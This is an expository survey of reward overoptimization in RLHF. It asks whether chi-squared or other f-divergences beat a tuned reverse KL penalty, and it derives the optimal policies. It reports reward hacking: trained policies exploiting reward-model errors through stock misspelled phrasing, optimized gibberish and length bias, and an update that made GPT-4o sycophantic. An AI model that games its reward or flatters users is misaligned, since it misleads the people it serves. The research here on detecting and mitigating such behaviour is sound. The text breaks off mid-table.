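# Does the Choice of Divergence Matter Once a Reverse KL Baseline Is Well Tuned?

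## Learned rewards, drift penalties and overoptimization

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Those scores only estimate what people want, so developers add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting version, usually the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Models trained with this penalty still learn to exploit errors in the scores, and several groups have proposed replacing it with other divergences. Researchers disagree about whether these work better than a carefully tuned reverse KL penalty.

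### From comparisons to a reward

A language model can be treated as a policy, π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. RLHF normally starts from a policy already fine-tuned on good example answers, called the reference policy, π_ref. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reviews the standard recipe, in which developers sample two responses to the same prompt from π_ref and a human labeler picks the better one. The prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l together form a preference pair.

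Training needs a number for each response, and a comparison only gives an ordering. The Bradley–Terry model bridges the two. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by 2 wins about 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the win probabilities.

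Developers usually estimate the scores with a copy of the reference policy, to which they add a layer that outputs a single number. They train this network to maximize the probability of the labelers' recorded choices by minimizing the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the preference pairs. The fitted function is the proxy reward.

The comparisons constrain the proxy reward only for the kinds of responses they cover. Two reward models can agree on every pair in the data and still give very different scores to a response unlike anything the labelers saw. A policy that trains against the proxy will start to produce such responses, with styles, lengths or formats that were rare in the data, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the resulting drop in accuracy from the training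 responses to the optimized policy's responses the "reward-model generalization gap".

Learned reward models are often biased toward longer text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries that people had edited to improve. When the edits also shortened the summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three-quarters of the time. A policy trained against that reward model can raise its score somewhat just by writing more.

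Reward models can make much stranger errors than favoring long answers. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a reward model at the top of a public benchmark scored optimized gibberish above answers from GPT-5, although it gave random gibberish low scores. So only a small subset of unfamiliar responses produces the dangerous errors, but optimization is very good at finding them.

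### The reverse KL penalty

The standard defence is to make the policy pay for moving away from π_ref. Training maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

and both averages run over responses sampled from the policy in training. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio: it equals 10 for a response that the trained policy produces ten times as often as the reference policy does. Reverse KL is the average of its logarithm. The coefficient β sets the price, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to home. In practice developers subtract β times the log density ratio from each response's reward and hand the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO).

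Stiennon and colleagues included the term to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Lambert writes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reverse KL was still the most common choice in 2026. Lambert adds that many other regularizers have appeared in the literature and then disappeared from the next generation of models.

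The objective has an exact solution. Divide it by −β, so that the task becomes to minimize the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The quantity to minimize equals the KL divergence from π to this new distribution, minus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

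π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant for the prompt. This is the exponential tilt of the reference policy. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially in its reward.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates overoptimization with three responses. The reference policy gives two ordinary responses a probability of 49% each and a third response 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a spurious feature earns the third the highest proxy reward. Under the reference policy the proxy looks sound, because it ranks the two common responses correctly and the third rarely comes up. Tilting the policy slightly towards the proxy reward therefore raises average quality above its starting value of 0.743. The best response starts out 24.5 times as likely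 as the third, but the third overtakes it once its lead in proxy reward exceeds about 3.2β. As β shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the third response, which is the worst, and average quality falls towards 0.4.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used the exponential tilt to remove the separate reward model altogether. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), follows in four steps.

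1. Take logarithms of the tilt formula and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Any reward can thus be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it.
2. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. This is fortunate, since computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response.
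3. The chance that y_w beats y_l is now σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).
4. Fit π itself to the preference pairs by minimizing the average of −log of that probability.

The last step is a plain classification loss, which requires no sampling from the model during training and no reinforcement learning. The reverse KL penalty remains as the logarithm around each density ratio, and β times that logarithm acts as an implicit reward. A different divergence would replace the logarithm with a different function. DPO policies can also exploit errors in what they infer from limited preference data, as policies trained against an explicit reward model can.

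### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true objective stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward no longer tracks what people wanted.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to summarize Reddit posts, using an early version of their reward model and a range of values of β. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the labelers liked them less and less, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. A heavily optimized policy's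 summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics includes the phrase "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise?" Nearly the same phrase, misspelling included, appears in its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and about a roommate who secretly charged a guest rent. The rough gist of each post survives, which suggests that the policy had learned a stock wording that the reward model overrated and was fitting every post into it.

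A related problem occurred in a deployed product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more eager to please, and the company withdrew it within days. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update had generally looked good.

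Asking people to judge every policy at every stage of training costs too much for a systematic study. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and measured both proxy and gold reward as optimization went on. Much of the later research uses a version of this setup, with a larger reward model or a judge model supplying the gold reward. Its limitation is that the gold reward model also makes errors, which are counted as correct.

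Best-of-n sampling can also optimize a proxy, without reinforcement learning or any change to the model. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The standard formula for the resulting reverse KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 6 when n is 1,000.

### Other divergences

Reverse KL is one of a large family called f-divergences. Each is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and equals the average of f(u) over responses from the reference policy, where u is the response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and the choice of f determines how heavily it penalizes different disagreements.

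The derivative f′ is more informative. β f′(u) is the rate at which the penalty increases as probability is added to a response with density ratio u. Adding a constant to f′ has no effect, because any probability one response gains is lost by others, so only the change in f′ with u matters. The last column of the table gives this change between u = 1, where a response is as common as before, and u = 100, where it is a hundred times as common.

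| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | Rise in f′ from u = 1 to u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | 4.6 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | 0.99 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.68 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | 198 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | ½(u − 1)² + u log u | u + log u | 104 |

Papers scale these divergences differently. The Jensen–Shannon function here comes from *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) and gives twice the usual value of that divergence. The last row follows *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), which halves the chi-squared term. Such factors matter when comparing two penalties at the same β, because they change how strongly each penalty restrains the policy.

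Chi-squared can also be written as an average over the trained policy's responses. Reverse KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. A response that has become 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9 in the first average and 1,000 in the second.

Wang and colleagues propose forward KL, which grows when the trained policy abandons responses that the reference policy often gives, as a way to keep outputs varied. They present Jensen–Shannon as another way to balance reward against diversity. Huang and colleagues propose chi-squared to reduce overoptimization. They argue that reverse KL is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting the proxy's errors, and that chi-squared measures how far a reward model's accuracy on reference responses carries over to the trained policy. They add reverse KL to chi-squared because chi-squared alone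 can drive a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation behind DPO. The sum gives a DPO-like method called χPO, for which they prove a guarantee of robustness to overoptimization.

A developer who sees overoptimization under reverse KL already has simple remedies, such as raising β or stopping the run earlier. A new divergence therefore has to be compared with a well-tuned reverse KL baseline. When each penalty uses its best coefficient, does chi-squared or any other divergence achieve higher gold reward with the same flawed proxy, or does it only reach a point that reverse KL also reaches?

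## Moving along the reward–drift frontier or raising it

Plotting gold reward against drift makes that question easier to answer. Suppose a developer trains many policies with one method, varying β, the learning rate and training length, and plots each policy as a point. The upper edge of these points is the method's reward–drift frontier, which shows the best gold reward the method reaches at each amount of drift. With a flawed proxy, the frontier usually rises, peaks and then falls as drift increases. Raising β or stopping a run early moves a policy along the frontier, while a better method would raise the frontier, giving more gold reward for the same drift.

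When a paper claims that a new regularizer beats reverse KL, it can mean three things. The regularizer may have a higher peak, meaning that its best policy earns more gold reward when both methods are tuned. It may have a higher frontier, meaning that it earns more gold reward at every amount of drift that both methods reach. Or it may have a wider tolerance, meaning that more of its settings give good results. Papers often fail to separate these claims, but each can hold without the others, as the invented numbers below show. In this example, a developer runs each method at five values of β and counts a run as good if its gold reward is at least 5.

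| Method | Drift 1 | Drift 2 | Drift 3 | Drift 4 | Drift 5 | Best result | Good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL baseline | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Higher peak only | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Higher frontier only | 4 | 5.5 | – | – | – | 5.5 | 1 of 5 |
| Wider tolerance only | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 of 5 |

The method with the higher peak earns less reward than the baseline at small drifts, so the two curves cross. The method with the higher frontier earns more reward than the baseline at every drift where the two can be compared, but even its smallest β takes it only to a drift of 2, short of the region where the baseline does best. If it covered the whole range, its higher frontier would guarantee a higher peak as well. The method with the wider tolerance has exactly the same curve as the baseline, but its five runs all land between drifts of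 2 and 4, so a careless choice of β reduces reward only slightly.

Which claim matters depends on what the developer can measure. A developer with a trustworthy gold measure and the budget for a full sweep should care about the peak, but one who must choose β with limited evidence might accept a slightly lower peak in exchange for good results over a wider range of β.

### The sceptic's argument

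The case against new divergences has three premises:

1. A developer can tune reverse KL to reach any amount of drift.
2. At equal drift, different regularizers give equal gold reward.
3. Affordable tuning finds the right amount of drift.

So switching to another divergence adds nothing.

If reverse KL can reach any drift, and equal drift means equal gold reward, then some setting of reverse KL matches the best policy of any other divergence, so no other divergence can have a higher peak or frontier. Another divergence could still have a wider tolerance for a poorly chosen β. The argument therefore also needs the premise that tuning is practical, because this tolerance helps little if the developer will find a good β anyway.

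For an ideal policy, the premise about reaching any drift can nearly be proved. With λ = 1/β, the reverse KL of the exponential tilt from the reference on a single prompt is λ·E[r] − log Z, where E[r] is the mean reward under the tilted policy and Z is the tilt's rescaling constant. The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is E[r], and the derivative of E[r] is the variance of r under the tilted policy, so the reverse KL grows at the rate λ·Var(r), which is never negative. As the penalty weakens, drift rises smoothly from zero toward its limit, where the policy gives only the responses with the highest proxy reward. In the earlier example with three responses, where the top-scoring one started at 2%, that limit is −log 0.02, or about 3.9.

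However, two policies can be equally far from the reference even if one has learned to check its facts and the other has learned to pad its answers. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that equal drift gives equal gold reward, and only experiments can show whether that premise holds.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

The best-known evidence for the premise comes from Gao and colleagues. They started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and some used one with 6 billion. Their proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They held out a tenth of the gold-labelled comparisons for validation. The labels contained no noise, since the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred.

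They then described gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the reverse KL from the starting policy. One formula fitted best-of-n sampling and another fitted reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each setup. Roughly, a sets how fast R rises at first, and b sets how fast overoptimization reduces it. R peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold for very small drifts. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully on a run up to n = 60,000.

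Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, while *a* stayed nearly constant in reinforcement learning. A better reward model therefore raised the frontier and moved its peak to a higher KL. Policy size mattered less. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues ran almost all of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In one experiment, they fixed the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the penalty. With a stronger penalty, the policy settled at a smaller KL and its gold reward levelled off earlier. But the curves of gold reward against KL coincided, so the penalty moved policies along the frontier without measurably raising it. A developer could have reached any point on the curves by stopping an unpenalized run at the right moment.

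This supports the sceptic only for a narrow comparison. Gao and colleagues compared different strengths of reverse KL penalty with each other and with no penalty. They did not train with chi-squared or any other divergence, so applying their result to the whole family of divergences is an extrapolation. They also mostly kept PPO's default hyperparameters, and they warn that this result in particular could be sensitive to them.

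The runs without a penalty were still regularized. PPO discourages each update from moving the policy far from its own recent version, which indirectly slows its drift from the reference. Gao and colleagues write that they do not know why this indirect restraint seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. If it does, then how training restrains a policy matters as well as how far the policy ends up from the reference, which would weaken the sceptic's case.

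In the same experiment, the penalized runs earned more proxy reward at a given KL than the unpenalized ones but no more gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a report on using text-predicting models safely, points out that the penalized runs must therefore have learned different policies. The gold reward model scores the two kinds of policy alike, but human judges might not. The report still concludes, close to the sceptic's view, that it probably makes little difference whether KL regularization is explicit or comes from early stopping, as long as there is some.

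The tie in gold reward must also depend on how flawed the proxy is. If the proxy agreed with the gold reward model everywhere, the extra proxy reward that penalized runs earn at equal KL would also be extra gold reward, and the penalty would raise the frontier. The tie may arise because penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and the extra steps mostly go into exploiting the proxy's errors. A better proxy would have fewer errors to exploit.

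### The same curves without a reward model

DPO never queries a separate reward model, so it was not obvious that it would overoptimize in the same way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested it alongside two relatives, identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three start from the same margin m, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. They differ in the loss they apply to it:

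- DPO uses −log σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin grows, so a wider margin always lowers the loss.
- IPO uses (m − 1)², which is smallest at a margin of 1 and penalizes overshooting.
- SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m), which goes flat once the margin reaches 1.

All three keep DPO's logarithmic implicit reward, so the experiment tests different losses and leaves the divergence alone.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, at seven values of β. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three losses, this win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while their KL kept rising. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends with Gemma 2 2B on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness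 comparisons.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well, and it has the same form as their best-of-n formula. The data support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but they only weakly constrain its exact form.

IPO looked better than the other two methods. At the same β it generally ended at a lower KL and overoptimized less, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. But a method that drifts less at each β will have fewer runs past the peak even if its frontier is identical, so these results fit the claim that IPO tolerates a wider range of β at least as well as the claim that it has a higher frontier.

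The length penalty in the same paper tests more directly whether equal drift means equal gold reward. DPO tends to make answers longer, so Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion model with and without a penalty on length. The penalty changed the frontier. At low KL the penalized model had a lower win rate than the standard one, although it did better once they corrected for length. Both models still overoptimized, and the penalty may have made the problem worse. So a change to the objective can alter gold reward at equal drift, which contradicts the most general form of the sceptic's premise, but it can do so without providing the protection from overoptimization that advocates of new divergences promise.

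They also measured how well a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward. The link was stronger in small models and in policies with a small KL budget. This complicates the advice to raise β, because the little drift that a high β allows may go toward the easiest feature to exploit.

### What later work has changed

Later experiments have confirmed the basic hump many times. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with open models, then flipped a quarter of the preference labels to make the setup more realistic. With a single proxy trained on these noisy labels, reverse KL needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop overoptimization, and the policy lost a lot of gold reward. They then trained five proxies from different random seeds and either used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty when the five disagreed.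 With either method, a coefficient of 0.01 stopped overoptimization without a notable loss of gold reward. This shows that a policy trained with a well-chosen reverse KL coefficient can still get less gold reward than is achievable. It isn't evidence for chi-squared, because both methods change the reward and keep the divergence.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why equal drift need not mean equal gold reward. A KL penalty treats movement towards responses that the proxy can score reliably much as it treats movement towards those that it cannot. Dai, Chen and colleagues sorted the responses produced during training by whether the reward model's training data would support every token. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of pairs of supported responses, but on only 58% of pairs of unsupported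 ones, which is not far above chance. Two policies at the same KL could produce very different proportions of supported and unsupported responses.

The path a policy takes during training may also affect the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a penalty that weakens over time with reference resets, which periodically make the current policy the new reference. If training converged fully, the two methods would produce the same policy, because each reset multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), making i rounds equivalent to one round with coefficient β/i. In practice, the weakening penalty did better than a fixed one but did not match the resets.

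Some claims of a higher frontier are harder to assess because the methods do not share a horizontal axis. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) sweeps β and reports that its method, DAR, has the best trade-off between reward and KL on three datasets. But DAR has two KL terms, and the plot shows a blend of them for DAR, so the same plotted value does not mean the same distance from the original reference for every method. Even ordinary reverse KL can mislead in comparisons between different kinds of optimization, as Gao and colleagues warned after finding that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n.

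Lambert's textbook states that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to reach that distance. This conflicts with the overlapping gold curves of 2022. In a lecture for the accompanying course, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert calls the KL penalty the main practical way to limit overoptimization, along with more careful data and systems. That description would still fit a penalty that only moves policies along the frontier, because it can keep them from going past the peak.

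### How much drift is the right amount

Where the peak lies depends partly on how much preference data the developer has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work this out in a simple model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the responses suits any given prompt. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to reward. The trained policy can use M pairwise comparisons and may move a reverse KL of at most K from the reference. They prove that its average gain in gold reward is no larger than

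σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

By a standard inequality, drift limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), which explains why gold reward first grows like the square root of KL. The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of that many random draws.

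The bound applies to every policy, whatever regularizer produced it. Aouad and colleagues also show that, with a suitable set of comparisons and reference policy, maximizing the proxy under a reverse KL limit comes within a constant factor of the bound. In those cases, another divergence can improve little on reverse KL.

The proof helps the sceptic less than it might seem, because its proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's average proxy reward therefore always equals its average gold reward, so optimizing the proxy harder can stop raising the gold reward but never lowers it on average. The dispute over divergences is about what happens with real reward models, which fall short of this ideal.

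The model is more useful as a guide to tuning, because it implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Using 500 times as much data therefore justifies a budget larger by log 500, or about 6.2. Aouad and colleagues checked the predicted gain with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. Best-of-n and exponential tilting gave almost identical fits. These tests selected from or reweighted 8,192 responses per prompt from a fixed model, without training any policies. If the pattern carries over to training, developers will need to retune β when they move to a much larger preference dataset.

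A default β can be far from the best value. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with online DPO, in which a judge model repeatedly compares new pairs of the policy's own stories. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, provided the gold ratings. They tried β at 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The smallest value gave the highest gold rating, peaking at 1122 Elo points against 357 for the largest, although the ratings did not rise with every decrease in β. Since the best value was the smallest one tested, an even smaller one might have done better. Raychev and colleagues caution that their smoothed KL measurements do not establish a precise frontier.

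A new regularizer compared only with the run at β = 0.1 could have looked like a large improvement just by allowing more drift. The gold ratings also call for some caution, because in the same study's main runs, at β = 0.02, 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy began with the same line.

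## What changing the divergence does to the optimal policy

None of these experiments changed only the divergence. But for a policy that maximizes its objective exactly, we can derive the effect of such a change algebraically, and so test the sceptic's central premise that policies at equal drift earn equal gold reward. The premise holds in some important special cases. Outside them it fails, and either reverse KL or chi-squared can earn more gold reward, depending on which responses the proxy scores wrongly.

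### The general solution

Fix a prompt and write u(y) for the density ratio of response y. Training with an f-divergence penalty maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y)),

where the probabilities π(y) must sum to one and none may be negative. Suppose the best policy gives some probability to two different responses. Moving a little probability from one to the other cannot improve the objective, so the marginal gain, r − β f′(u), must be the same for both. Call this shared value λ. Then

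f′(u(y)) = (r(y) − λ) / β, or u(y) = (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ) / β ),

and λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one.

Because f is convex, f′ and its inverse are increasing, so the density ratio rises with proxy reward under every f-divergence. The choice of f determines only the shape of the rise. If a response's marginal gain is below λ even at u = 0, the optimal policy never produces it. This can happen under chi-squared, where f′(0) is −2, but not under reverse KL, where f′ falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) proves that the optimum is unique for any smooth, strictly convex f, including those that give some responses zero probability.

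The idea predates RLHF for language models. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) used f-divergences to limit how far each reinforcement learning update could move a policy, and it traced such penalties in general optimization back to 1992. Wang and colleagues brought the solution to DPO. They first divide the whole expression by a constant Z(x), which is correct for reverse KL but not for other divergences. They then switch to the general form, with λ inside the function. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* that adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the policy, because λ rises with the rewards, and does not change the Bradley–Terry win probabilities either.

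As β falls, every penalty moves the optimal policy from the reference to the responses with the highest proxy reward, as reverse KL does. The divergences in the table below differ only in the intermediate policies they produce.

Putting the divergences on a common scale makes the routes easier to compare. Let c be the reward at which a response keeps its old probability, and let w = (r − c) / (β f″(1)). The table uses the functions f given earlier.

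| Divergence | Density ratio u | w = 0.1 | w = 0.9 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | e^w | 1.11 | 2.46 | 148 |
| Forward KL | 1/(1 − w) | 1.11 | 10 | – |
| Jensen–Shannon | e^(w/2) / (2 − e^(w/2)) | 1.11 | 3.63 | – |
| Chi-squared | 1 + w, or 0 if that is negative | 1.10 | 1.90 | 6 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | solves u + log u = 1 + 2w | 1.10 | 2.07 | 8.8 |

The dashes mark values that cannot occur. Under forward KL, for example, c is always high enough to keep w below 1 for every response.

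### Exponential and linear growth

Suppose all proxy rewards lie between 0 and R. Under reverse KL, the density ratio is exp(r/β) / Z. Since Z is at least 1, the ratio can't exceed exp(R/β). Under chi-squared with the halved scaling, f(u) = ½(u − 1)², the ratio is 1 + (r − λ)/β wherever it is positive. Since λ is at least 0, this ratio can't exceed 1 + R/β. Huang and colleagues prove a bound of the same linear form for the sum of chi-squared and reverse KL. The reverse KL term in that sum also keeps every ratio above roughly exp(−R/β).

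The gap between these bounds can be very large. Suppose R/β = 10 and the reference policy gives a particular response once in 10,000 tries. If that response has proxy reward R and all others have 0, the reverse KL optimum produces it 69% of the time, compared with about 0.11% for the chi-squared optimum.

A sceptic can fairly object that this comparison uses the same β for both divergences, since a smaller β would let the chi-squared policy produce the response 69% of the time too. But tuning β can't remove the difference in shape. Each extra point of proxy reward multiplies the density ratio by the same factor under reverse KL, while under chi-squared it adds the same amount. When one β applies to many responses with different scores, reverse KL therefore gives the top-scoring responses a much larger share of the probability, relative to those in the middle, than chi-squared does.

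### Where the divergences agree

In the table, all five density ratios are nearly the same at w = 0.1. This holds for any smooth f. When u is close to 1, f′(u) is approximately f′(1) + f″(1)(u − 1), and putting this into the general solution gives

u(y) ≈ 1 + ( r(y) − E_ref[r] ) / ( β f″(1) ),

where E_ref[r] is the average proxy reward under the reference policy. The divergence now enters only through f″(1), which a change of β can cancel. Chi-squared has f″(1) = 2 and reverse KL has f″(1) = 1, so for small drift a chi-squared penalty with coefficient β gives nearly the same policy as a reverse KL penalty with coefficient 2β.

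The divergences themselves also agree near the reference, up to a constant factor. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) gives the approximation the sceptic needs, which is that every f-divergence with positive f″(1) is about f″(1)/2 times chi-squared there. *On f-Divergences* (2018) proves a version for mixtures. If a policy follows some fixed policy P with probability ε and the reference otherwise, its f-divergence divided by ε² approaches f″(1)/2 times the chi-squared divergence of P from the reference as ε goes to zero.

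*Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) expands an f-divergence as a series in u − 1, where u is the density ratio of the policy to the reference policy, which shows where divergences start to differ. The nth term is the average of (u − 1)ⁿ under the reference policy, multiplied by the nth derivative of f at 1 and divided by n!. The squared term is chi-squared. Reverse KL then subtracts a sixth of the average of (u − 1)³, a term that chi-squared lacks, so it penalizes large increases in probability less than chi-squared does. For reverse KL, the series converges only while u stays below 2.

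"Small drift" therefore has to mean that every density ratio is close to 1. A small average isn't enough, because a policy can have a low reverse KL while making a few rare responses many times more likely.

The divergences also agree, at any amount of drift, when a prompt's responses receive only two different proxy rewards, as when a program marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose the reference policy gives a high-scoring response with probability q. Responses with the same reward must have the same density ratio, so the whole policy depends only on its probability p of giving a high-scoring response. As β falls, p rises continuously from q towards 1, whichever penalty the developer uses. A tuned reverse KL penalty can therefore match any chi-squared policy except the one with p = 1, which chi-squared reaches at a finite β and reverse KL only approaches.

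With several prompts and a single β, the penalties no longer produce the same policies. Suppose the reference policy gets an easy prompt right 50% of the time and a hard one right 1% of the time. Reverse KL multiplies the odds of success on both prompts by the same factor, so a factor of 99 brings the easy prompt to 99% and the hard one to 50%. When chi-squared brings the easy prompt to 99%, the hard one reaches only about 3%. The penalties can produce the same policies on any one prompt, but they divide the total drift between prompts differently.

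### Imitating chi-squared with a different reward

Suppose a policy has density ratios u(y), all of them positive. Give each response the new reward β log u(y) and train under a reverse KL penalty with coefficient β. The exponential tilt then multiplies each reference probability by exp(log u(y)) = u(y), so the optimum is the policy we started with. For the chi-squared optimum, the new reward is

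r̃(y) = β log( 1 + (r(y) − λ) / (2β) ).

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive this conversion for chi-squared and several other divergences. Almost any policy is a reverse KL optimum for some reward, but the conversion is informative because, on each prompt, the new reward is an increasing function of the old one. For chi-squared, the function is a logarithm of the proxy reward, so it compresses differences between high scores. For forward KL, they prove that the function curves upward, which exaggerates those differences. Forward KL is therefore a poor choice for protecting against errors in the highest scores, even if it makes responses more varied.

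The exact conversion is awkward to use in practice. λ depends on β and on the scores of all possible responses to the prompt, so it differs from prompt to prompt and has to be estimated. Responses to which the chi-squared policy assigns zero probability would need a reward of minus infinity. Simpler changes, such as capping the proxy reward, can have much the same effect.

How much this helps the sceptic depends on what counts as tuning. If tuning includes reshaping the reward, a reverse KL baseline can match any chi-squared optimum, or come arbitrarily close when that optimum gives some responses zero probability. If tuning only means changing β, the baseline can't match some chi-squared policies, and some of those can be much better.

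### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is ordinary and common, B is better and less common, and C is rare and exploits a flaw in the reward model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gold reward | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Under reverse KL, the three probabilities are proportional to 0.9, 0.099t and 0.001t², where t = exp(1/β). Under chi-squared, with s = 1/(2β), the density ratios are 1 − 0.101s, 1 + 0.899s and 1 + 1.899s. In each ratio, s is multiplied by the proxy reward minus 0.101, the average proxy reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared formulas hold until A's probability reaches zero at s = 9.9. The next table compares the two penalties at equal reverse KL, in nats (natural-log units), and then at the β that gives each its highest gold reward.

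| Penalty | β | Reverse KL | A | B | C | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
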